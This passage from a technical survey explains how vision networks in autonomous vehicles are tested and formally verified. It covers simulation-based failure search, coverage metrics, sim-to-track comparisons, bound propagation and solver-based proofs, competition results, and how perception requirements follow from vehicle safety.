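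The limits for single boxes may be weak. Hoeffding's inequality is one of the tools proposed for calculating them, and AutoSpec's guarantee comes from it. For a box with 1,000 samples and no mistakes, it gives an upper limit of 3.9 per cent on the error rate. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 150 million samples in the box. The zero-failure bound requires only 29,956, because it uses the fact that no mistakes occurred. Developers who draw the boxes around the same samples they use to calculate the limits are also reusing their test data.

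Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two calculations to future work. They accept that the resulting guarantee would be weaker than a proof that failures never happen, but they consider such a proof infeasible in an uncertain environment. They also note that a monitor could make any network safe by rejecting every input, but the network would then be useless. A manufacturer that reports the failure rate on accepted images therefore also has to report how many images the monitor rejects.

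## Simulation and the search for failures

A tester on the road may wait a long time for a pedestrian to step out between parked cars on a rainy night. A simulator, a program that computes what the car's sensors would record in an artificial scene, can produce that encounter in seconds without endangering anyone. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) gives this as one reason for simulating, calling exhaustive real-world testing costly, impractical and dangerous.

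Simulation also provides the ground truth. If the tester places a pedestrian 13 metres ahead, the correct distance is 13 metres, and nobody has to label the image. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that such labels are easy to get in simulation and more expensive in real experiments. Someone still has to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, but once per type of object rather than once per image. The tester can also add rain to a scene and leave everything else unchanged. The simulator closes the loop, because it computes each image from the car's current position.

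### One search, step by step

Falsification is an automated search for inputs or scenarios that break a requirement. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for such searches. Because nobody can formally specify correct perception, VerifAI checks a requirement on the whole vehicle instead.

In one of their examples, a broken-down car and some traffic cones block the road, and a simulated car has to change lanes to get past. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones from the camera image, and the lane change begins when the estimate falls below 15 metres. The search works as follows:

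1. The tester describes a family of scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which a position or an angle can be a range instead of a fixed value. In this example, the objects' positions and orientations, the colour of the broken-down car, and the test car's speed and reaction time can all vary.
2. VerifAI picks a value for each of these parameters and sends them to the simulator.
3. The simulator renders the camera image, the network estimates the distance, the controller steers, and the simulator moves the car and renders the next image. This repeats until the run ends.
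4. A monitor scores how close the run came to breaking the requirement.
5. VerifAI records any violation in a table, chooses the next scene and returns to step 2.

If the car must always stay more than *d* metres from the cones, the score is

ρ = minₜ dist(*t*) − *d*

where dist(*t*) is the distance at time *t*. A negative score means that the car came too close. A plain pass or fail would give the search no direction until it found its first failure, but a score of 0.2 metres is closer to failure than one of 0.9. VerifAI has two methods that use this. Cross-entropy sampling draws a batch of scenes and then concentrates on scenes similar to those with the lowest scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the scene parameters and uses it to choose the next scene. Other methods, such as uniform random sampling, ignore the scores.

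The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The test car changed lanes too late and crashed into the broken-down car. Developers can add such failures to the training data, but they then need new scenes for the next test.

### Why the search varies scenes instead of pixels

Five seconds of images from the braking car's camera consist of 90 million values, and almost every combination of them is noise. By contrast, testing every combination of 20 values for each of three scene parameters takes only 8,000 simulations, and each one shows a plausible street scene for which the right answer is known.

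Searching for failures by changing individual pixels is feasible if the search stays close to a single image. Adversarial attacks use the network's weights to calculate which tiny changes in brightness would increase its error most, and they often produce a wrong answer quickly. But *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) argues that these changes may be unrealistic and don't predict the variety of failures in operation.

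A search over scene parameters can only find failures that depend on those parameters. If the tester had made the broken-down car blue in every scene, the search would never have found the problem with orange cars. Adding parameters quickly makes an exhaustive search impractical, since ten parameters with 20 values each give about 10 trillion scenes.

### Searching for likely failures

Some failures require such improbable events that fixing them is not a priority. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, and demonstrates it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. At each time step *t*, a program chooses a disturbance *a*ₜ, such as sensor noise or a movement by a pedestrian. Through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, it gets better at finding sequences that

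maximise log *p*(*a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₂) + … + log *p*(*a*ₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure

Here *p* is the probability of each disturbance given what came before. Suppose fog makes the braking car's network miss a pedestrian in one image out of ten, independently each time. The probability of three misses in a row just as the car should brake is then one in 1,000. If the probability that a stone breaks the camera at that moment is one in a million, the method favours the three misses, although both sequences end in a collision.

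*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures that were more likely to occur than those from an older tree-search method, and it found them more efficiently.

The method often finds failures that no system could avoid, and it keeps finding the same types, as Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. For example, if a pedestrian jumps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, even perfect perception won't prevent a collision, because the car needs 12 metres to brake to a stop. Corso and colleagues found a larger and more varied set of failures after adding knowledge about driving to the search. *FATE-VLA* (2026), which tests vision-language-action models, reduces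 repetition by favouring scenes unlike those already tested. It also trains a second model on earlier results to predict which scenes are likely to cause failures.

Testing against a requirement on the whole vehicle also misses perception errors that happen not to cause a crash. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) therefore searches for failures of perception itself. It adds disturbances to recorded sensor data and looks for the most likely sequence that makes the system lose track of another vehicle or wrongly predict its path.

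### When to stop

A search that finds a failure shows that the system breaks the requirement, at least in simulation, but a search that finds none proves nothing about the scenes it didn't try. If one scene in 10,000 within the family leads to a failure, a test of 1,000 random scenes has a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures. A guided search does better only if the scores get lower as the scenes get closer to a failure. If the network overlooks the cones only in front of one shade of orange, all other colours may score equally well, and the scores then can't guide the search towards that shade.

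Random sampling gives a statistical limit on the failure rate within the family of scenes, but a guided search doesn't, because it chooses each scene based on earlier results.

Testers therefore often stop when they run out of time or reach a coverage target, which is a list of things the tests must include. For the braking car, the list might be the 240 combinations of weather, lighting, distance and posture. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of values occur together in some test. Five distance bands and four postures make 20 pairs, and 20 well-chosen tests cover these and all the other pairs.

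There are 48 combinations of weather, lighting and posture, and 20 tests can include at most 20 of them. At least 28, perhaps including a crouching person in rain at night, remain untested. Covering every combination of three values takes 80 tests. Even then, one test of a crouching person in rain at night is weak evidence of how the system handles the countless other scenes that fit this description.

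Input Distribution Coverage chooses test conditions automatically. It uses a neural network to compress images into a few features, then counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this count correlates strongly with fault detection. But if the images used to train the network include no wheelchair users, the network may not have a feature that represents them.

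### Counting neurons

Testers of conventional software count how many lines of the program their tests have run. This is of little use for a neural network, because nearly the same lines run for every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image / all neurons

Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage falls from 67 to 17 per cent when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 58 and 84 per cent of the neurons in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019)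 cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost 100 per cent, and reports that unusual behaviour can still occur after coverage is complete.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage helps find faults. They modified two adversarial attacks so that the resulting images would activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success, only 2 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness negative.

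Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, compared test sets of equal size on nine pairs of networks and datasets and found that measures based on neuron coverage generally didn't correlate with fault detection. A measure of how much the network's internal values differed from those on the training data did better, with a moderate or stronger correlation on more than half of the pairs. Earlier researchers had concluded that coverage reflects the ability to reveal faults because it rose when they added adversarial images to a test set. Chen and colleagues repeated this with a control. On one network, 5,000 ordinary images gave a coverage of 58.5 per cent by a finer-grained measure. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8 per cent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.5 per cent, so the increase came from the larger number of images.

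Defenders of coverage blame how researchers have measured it. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue that neurons don't work independently, so counting them one by one makes little sense. Their alternative, NLC, measures how widely a layer's outputs vary and how they vary together. They report that it correlates with both a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal errors.

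Kim and colleagues reply that NLC can't serve as a stopping rule, because it has no maximum. It can also fall when a tester adds tests. If two images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments with shuffled images, the result varied by up to 10.4 per cent.

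Kim and colleagues also dispute how the defenders tested NLC. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of 10,000 ordinary images should score higher than a set of slightly altered images that the network still classified as before. When Kim and colleagues planted faults in 101 copies of a network, the altered images exposed 46 of the faulty copies and the ordinary images exposed 44. The assumption therefore doesn't always hold, though the difference is small.

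The evidence against using neuron coverage to decide when to stop testing is therefore strong. It is weaker for failures on ordinary images, because most of these studies count successful adversarial attacks as faults. Even a better coverage measure would describe only the network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider neural coverage limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

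### From the simulator to a test track

A failure in simulation may be an artefact of the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this by repeating simulated scenes with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They first built a virtual copy of the site from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian starts, how far the pedestrian walks before stopping, and how long the pause lasts. The car had to keep its centre more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's.

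VerifAI sampled 1,294 scenes at random, and the car broke the requirement in 2 per cent of them. The team had chosen the ranges to sample from, so this figure doesn't estimate the failure rate on real roads. The team then selected seven scenes to run on the track: two failures, three passes close to failures and two passes surrounded by other passes. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half day.

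| Scene | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The simulator was a useful guide to which scenes were dangerous. On the track, the car was unsafe in 5 of the 8 runs of scenes that had failed in simulation, including one in which it hit the dummy, but in only 1 of the 15 runs of scenes that had passed. Still, the track result differed from the simulated one in 4 of the 23 runs. In three of them, a simulated failure didn't recur. The fourth is more worrying, because the car nearly hit the dummy in a scene that had passed in simulation with the second-largest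 distance of the seven scenes. The car was safe in the other two runs of that scene, so one run per scene is not enough, even on the track.

The collision happened because the car's software, Apollo, failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues attributed one of the other five unsafe runs to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and four to poor planning. A tester who uses a requirement on the whole vehicle therefore has to diagnose each failure before attributing it to perception. Apollo's perception relied on lidar in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about simulated camera images.

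To measure the gap between simulation and reality, the team re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. The Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in metres or seconds, was 5 to 11 between the real and simulated paths and 1.1 to 3.7 between repeated simulations of the same run. The repeated simulations differed because Apollo, or its connection to the simulator, didn't behave identically each time. A small enough distance would let engineers transfer a safety result from the simulator to the real car, but even the safest of the seven scenes had a simulated margin of only 3.45 metres, which a deviation of 5 metres could eliminate.

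For a camera network, a tester can measure the gap more directly by recreating real scenes in the simulator and running the network on the real and simulated images of each scene. The most important cases are those where the network fails only on the real image, because a search in simulation would miss them.

### Generated images and worlds

Conventional simulators draw objects from stored shapes and surface textures, and the resulting images often look artificial. Neural rendering instead trains a network on recordings of a real street so that it can produce images of that street from new viewpoints. A learned world model predicts the next images from earlier ones and the vehicle's actions. *Where World Models Break* (2026) cites one such model, dWorldEval, as a way to evaluate robot controllers.

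Generated images are becoming more realistic. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* describes a generator whose images people rated as up to 90 per cent more realistic than those from earlier methods. But an image that looks real to people may affect the tested network differently from a photograph, so the comparison with real images remains necessary.

Learned generators can also lose the main advantage of simulation, which is known ground truth. A conventional simulator has a list of every object and its position, but a world model may produce only images. If a tester requests a pedestrian in every image and the generator omits them from one in 100, the tester will wrongly count those images as misses by the network. The resulting 1 per cent label error is enough to hide a failure rate of one in 10,000. If the tester uses another detector to label the images, that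 detector's mistakes become part of the ground truth.

The generator may also share the tested network's blind spots. If both learned from recordings with almost no wheelchair users, the generator will rarely produce them or will draw them badly. The tester could then search a million generated streets without finding out how the network responds to a real wheelchair user. Training the generator on separate recordings and requesting rare objects both reduce this risk. The tester also needs to stage some of the generated scenes with real objects and cameras, including scenes that the network passed, since checking only the failures would never reveal a case like M3.

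## Proving properties of a network over sets of images

A proof covers every image in a mathematically described set, including images that nobody has rendered or photographed. It can therefore rule out failures within that set that even a million simulated scenes might miss. Engineers have to choose the set before the proof starts. If they choose it badly, even a correct proof can give them almost no information about how the network will behave on the road.

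Verification tools work in two main ways. Some translate the network into equations and inequalities and pass these to a general-purpose solver. Others use bound propagation, which takes the whole input set through the network layer by layer and calculates a range guaranteed to contain the output.

### A proof for two neurons

Consider an image with only two pixels, whose brightness values *a* and *b* each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A small network computes

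*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

At least one of the two terms is always zero, and the other is the difference in brightness, so *y* is never more than 0.2. Suppose an engineer wants to prove the weaker property that *y* is at most 0.3.

The simplest form of bound propagation keeps one interval per neuron. Both *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU produces a value from 0 to 0.2, and the sum lies between 0 and 0.4. The upper bound of 0.4 is twice the true maximum because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although they can't both be positive at once. This bound is too loose to prove that *y* is at most 0.3.

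Interval bounds are therefore sound but incomplete. Any property they prove holds, because the true output always lies within the calculated range, but here they fail to prove a true property.

Splitting the input set removes the looseness. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most 0.2, so *y* is at most 0.2. If *b* is larger, the same argument works with the roles swapped. The two cases cover all the images, so the bound of 0.2 holds for the whole set. Branch-and-bound tools automate this by repeatedly splitting the problem and bounding the parts until they have proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

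A better bound can make some of the splitting unnecessary. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds *z*/2 + 0.1. Adding this line for both neurons gives

*y* ≤ (*a* − *b*)/2 + 0.1 + (*b* − *a*)/2 + 0.1 = 0.2

The brightness values cancel, which leaves the exact maximum. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer, so tools usually need to use splitting as well.

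A solver looks for a counterexample instead. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input *x* between −0.2 and 0.2 and output *z* becomes

*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *x*, *z* ≤ 0.2*d*, *z* ≤ *x* + 0.2(1 − *d*)

where *d* is 0 or 1. Setting *d* to 1 forces *z* to equal *x*, and setting it to 0 forces *z* to be zero. The engineer adds the constraint that *y* is greater than 0.3, and the solver searches for values that satisfy everything. There are none, which proves the property. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) do the same with logical formulas. Such encodings are complete in principle, but a solver may need more time than anyone has.

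### Why exact answers can take so long

Every neuron whose input may be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. The two-neuron network has at most four, but 100 such neurons can give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Solvers can often rule out most cases without examining them individually. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved it quickly for every network could be used to solve a large class of other hard problems quickly.

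One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single neuron can check this condition:

ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The result is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1). For *x* between 0 and 1, this is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes the values in between. Finding an input that makes all these results zero solves the 3-SAT problem, and no known method does this quickly for every such problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Because the answers are known in advance, the networks can expose errors in the verification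 tools.

### How large a network the tools can handle

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, up from eight teams a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample.

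That success rate of 94 per cent doesn't predict how the tool would do on a new network. The people who proposed the problems also chose their difficulty, and a deliberately simple baseline tool solved 1,551 of them. The types of network are more informative:

| Network | Size | Input |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons | 5 numbers |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 32 × 32 pixels |
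| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 32 × 32 pixels |
| VGG-16 classifier | 138 million parameters | 150,528 pixel values |

Parameters are the weights and biases. The largest network, VGG-16, is well over the limit of about 10,000 neurons that Bensalem and colleagues gave for approximate proofs in 2023. But the competition had only 18 problems for it, and some of them changed a single pixel. The braking car's images have 12 times as many values as VGG-16's. The competition also included a version of the object detector YOLO that used 52 by 52 pixel images and had a much smaller network in place of its main part. The property to be proved was that at least one box would still report the original object, which doesn't rule out additional false reports.

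Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, made a more systematic measurement by running α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that he had trained to be provably robust, using 10,000 test images for each and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. One of them classified 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 66.0 per cent, the tool proved that the answer stays correct if every pixel value changes by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. It ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent. Training for stronger guarantees lowered ordinary accuracy considerably. A network trained to tolerate changes of 8 levels classified only 57.2 per cent of the unchanged images correctly, and the tool proved that its answer stays correct under such changes for 35.5 per cent.

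Verification tools also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked independently. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers, so the two can give different answers close to the boundary of a property.

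### Randomised smoothing for larger networks

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it doesn't analyse the weights. The developer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. A slight change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability *p* above one half, no change smaller than

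*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can overturn the result. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all 10,000 noisy copies of an image produce the answer "pedestrian". The zero-failure calculation then gives a *p* of at least 0.9993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, so *R* is 0.80. For the braking car's image, this allows one of the 1.8 million values to change by almost 0.8. If all of them change equally, each can change by only 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness level.

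The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single image. At ten images a second, the car would have to run the network 100,000 times a second to use the vote. The noise can also hide a distant pedestrian. Smoothing is therefore most useful for tasks with time to spare, such as analysing a medical scan, and for changes that are small in this sense.

### Which images the proof covers

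The usual input set contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of a labelled image by at most ε. For small ε, this covers sensor noise and many adversarial attacks, but not changes in the weather. Increasing ε to cover them doesn't work. If a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60 and the road behind it 120, changes of up to 30 levels can make both 90, so the pedestrian disappears and even a perfect detector could not give the same answer. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, similarly point out that a set large enough to contain a night image also contains images that no camera could produce.

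Engineers can describe realistic changes with fewer numbers:

| Input set | What varies | Unrealistic images included | Real images left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | every pixel separately | artificial noise patterns | night, fog, movement |
| Brightness | one number | few | new shadows, headlights |
| Camera movement, as pixel ranges | every pixel, within its range | mixtures of several views | larger movements |
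| Generative model | a few numbers | the generator's mistakes | anything it cannot draw |
| Simulator | the scene settings | the simulator's mistakes | anything it does not model |
| Blend of two renders | one number | double exposures | most real intermediate conditions |

When a camera moves, the set of possible images can quickly become too large for a proof. In the competition's MetaRoom problems, a camera moves along one axis or turns about another, and each pixel in the input set can independently take any value between its lowest and highest during the movement. The set therefore also contains images that combine pixels from different camera positions. The example movements are a turn of 0.00025 degrees and a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

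A generative model avoids these mixtures. In another set of competition problems, a generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The tool must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for small ranges of the five numbers. But the two networks were trained together, so their errors may match. If the generator draws a vehicle too large and the estimator has learned to match that size to the requested distance, the proof succeeds even though the estimator would be wrong about a real vehicle.

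Girard-Satabin and colleagues include a simulator in the proof instead. In their framework, CAMUS, *s* stands for the scene settings, *g* for the simulator that turns them into an image, and *p* for the perception component that tries to recover them. The property is

for every *s* in *S*: ‖*s* − *p*(*g*(*s*))‖ ≤ ε

where *S* is the set of all permitted scenes. The component must therefore recover the settings to within ε. In practice, engineers may require only the relevant ones, such as the number and positions of pedestrians. This property has a clear meaning for every scene, but the solver needs the simulator as mathematics, and the team left that problem for later work.

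Their demonstration used black-and-white images in which each white pixel was an obstacle. The network had to signal a change of direction if any obstacle was in the bottom half. The SMT solver z3 proved that it always did, in 0.04 seconds for images of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5 and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. None of the three other solvers finished the largest case within an hour. By the team's count, there were 19,650 possible images of that size, few enough to test one by one. If the solver's only constraint on the images was that each pixel is 0 or 1, as the published description suggests, the proof covers 2⁴⁹ images, or about 560 trillion. In either case, "any white pixel in the bottom half" completely specifies what the network must detect, and pedestrian detection has no such specification.

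### Steering in conditions that nobody drove

Ghalan and colleagues applied bound propagation to networks that steer a car in the CARLA simulator. The car drove at a constant 8.94 metres per second (20 mph) on a highway and an urban main road. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions and another on a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have 5,152, 15,456, 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs. They are simplified copies of larger networks, which the team trained first and did not try to verify.

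For each of a series of camera positions, the team rendered the same view in clear conditions and in, say, fog. The input set consists of all blends of the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s* (*x*_fog − *x*_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1

Only the strength *s* varies, so the bounds remain fairly tight. The team divided the range of *s* into 16 parts and used CROWN to bound the steering in each. With four parts, the bound in one case was 7 per cent above the limit.

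They had first tried a standard formula for fog, in which objects fade with distance. It matched the simulator's foggy images fairly well (*R*² = 0.848), but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. Images can therefore closely resemble a condition pixel by pixel and still affect the network differently. They also rejected a collection of real photographs because its clear and foggy views came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint. They left out rain because CARLA renders it with random variation over time.

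The steering limit comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. A steering error Δ that lasts *T* seconds moves a car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L* sideways by approximately

*v*²*T*²Δ / (2*L*)

With a *T* of 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 metres. The team fitted this value of *T* to the highway laps and used it unchanged on the urban road. A network passes if the change in steering caused by the fog, averaged over the whole lap, stays within the limit however the fog's strength varies from position to position. Testing ten strengths at each of the urban road's 133 positions would require 10¹³³ combinations. The bound covers all of these and every strength in between, and takes a few minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

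The team compared the proofs with simulated laps driven at full strength:

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | stayed in lane, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed-trained | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved |
| Urban, clear-trained | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
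| Urban, mixed-trained | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, proved |

Ten of the 12 verdicts match the laps. The highway results are weaker evidence than they look because the team fitted *T* on that road, though they report that these verdicts hold over a 1.7-fold range of *T*. In the two mismatches, no constant strength breaks the limit, but a sequence of strengths that varies from one position to the next reaches about 1.2 times the limit. CARLA can't vary its weather like that along a road. Real fog can be patchy, but the patches don't usually occur in the worst possible order.

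Ghalan and colleagues conclude that a network that fails at intermediate strengths of fog or low sun would have passed a check of only the full-strength images. For the clear-trained network on the urban road, the average steering change was 0.69 of the limit in full fog but 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 of the limit at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60.

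However, they never drove the intermediate strengths. In these two cases, the car left its lane at full strength even though the calculated change was within the limit, so the criterion missed the failure. The fog result is also marginal, since shortening *T* from 1.85 to about 1.84 seconds would bring the value of 1.01 within the limit.

Averaging the steering error may explain the missed failures. The 133 positions represent about 213 seconds of driving. By the team's formula, a steering error of twice the limit takes the car out of its lane in 1.3 seconds, but even ten seconds of that error would add less than a tenth of the limit to the average. Errors to the left and right also cancel. The team chose the average because a limit on the single worst image had rejected networks that drove well, but a limit on the average over every few seconds would better reflect how quickly a car can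 leave its lane.

The criterion also allows the disturbance to cause the full 0.668 metres of drift, although the mixed-trained urban network already drifted by up to 0.40 metres in clear conditions. In low sun, the only urban case with a successful proof, the network drifted by up to 2.19 feet (0.668 metres), the entire margin. The proof therefore bounds the average change in steering, but the conclusion that the car stays in its lane depends on a fitted constant and a small number of simulated laps.

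Blending clear and foggy images also only approximates thinner fog. Suppose full fog lets through half of the light from an object 20 metres away and 6 per cent from one 80 metres away. Fog of half that density would let through 71 and 25 per cent. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images gives 75 and 53 per cent, so the distant object is about twice as visible as it should be. Similarly, a blend of day and night images shows sunlight and headlight beams together. Rendering several densities of fog and blending only between neighbouring ones would bring the set closer to real conditions, but would require more renders and more bounds.

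### Twenty-three points on an aircraft

For some tasks, the acceptable outputs are hard to describe. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that finds 23 specific points on a parked aircraft. Another program uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64-by-64-pixel images. For each point, it produces a map of scores, and the highest score marks the point's location.

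Earlier methods limited the error of each point separately. Suppose the calculation tolerates errors in two points as long as the errors differ by at most 2 pixels. Separate limits of equal size can then be at most 1 pixel each, because errors of +1 and −1 already differ by 2. These limits would rule out a shift of both points by 3 pixels in the same direction, even though the calculation tolerates it. Luo and Liu avoid this by writing the requirement as a set of linear inequalities over all 23 points together.

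The method uses bound propagation to enclose all the score maps the network could produce for the input set. A MILP solver then searches this enclosure for maps whose highest scores break the joint requirement. If there are none, the network is robust for that image. If the solver finds some, the result is unknown, because the enclosure also contains maps the network can't produce. The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

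The team pasted people and vehicles into 200 images and formed input sets from blends of the original and altered versions. With one pasted object that didn't overlap the aircraft, the results were as follows:

| Tolerance | No failure in 100 random samples | Proved with joint requirement | Proved with separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| Half | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
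| One fifth | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| One tenth | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

The full tolerance is 10 degrees of rotation about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres of displacement along the three axes. Each percentage covers only the images on which the network met the tolerance before the change. At one tenth of the full tolerance, there were 97 such images. The method proved robustness for 10 of them, and random sampling found no failure in 86. For the 76 images with neither a proof nor a known failure, nobody knows whether the network has undiscovered failures or the bounds are too loose. Robustness was harder to prove with objects in front of the aircraft. With four objects and the full tolerance, the method proved robustness for 51.6 per cent of the images, and each check took almost four minutes on average.

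As with the fog, the input set contains images that no camera would record, such as the half-transparent person produced by blending a picture of a person with the same picture without them. The set doesn't include images of the same person standing a metre to the left, which matter more at an airport. Luo and Liu also tested brightness changes of one or two levels and contrast changes of up to 1 per cent, far smaller than the smallest changes people notice.

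A linear approximation converts the limits on position and orientation into limits on the points, so a proof about the points doesn't strictly guarantee that the aircraft's calculated position stays within its limits. Luo and Liu also take the tolerances of 10 degrees and up to 20 metres as given, rather than deriving them from the error that a vehicle relying on that position could safely tolerate.

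## Deriving the perception requirement from the safety of the whole system

Engineers can easily specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though they can't specify which images show one. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose first specifying what the whole vehicle must do, then deriving the requirements for the perception component from that. The tolerance for perception errors then follows from the vehicle's physics and its controller, whereas Luo and Liu assumed their tolerances of 10 degrees and 20 metres.

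### How far off the distance may be

Suppose the braking car's controller brakes whenever the network's distance estimate *e* is at most *v*²/16 + 2. On a dry road, the car can still stop in time as long as the true distance *d* is greater than *v*²/16. If this condition holds at the start and every step preserves it, it is an invariant, and the car never reaches the pedestrian. The engineer then only has to find which perception errors preserve the invariant.

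The controller makes a new decision with each image, ten times a second:

- If the car brakes, the distance *d* and the stopping distance *v*²/16 shrink by the same amount, so the car can still stop.
- If the car doesn't brake, it travels *v*/10 metres before the next image. It can then still stop only if *d* was greater than *v*²/16 + *v*/10.

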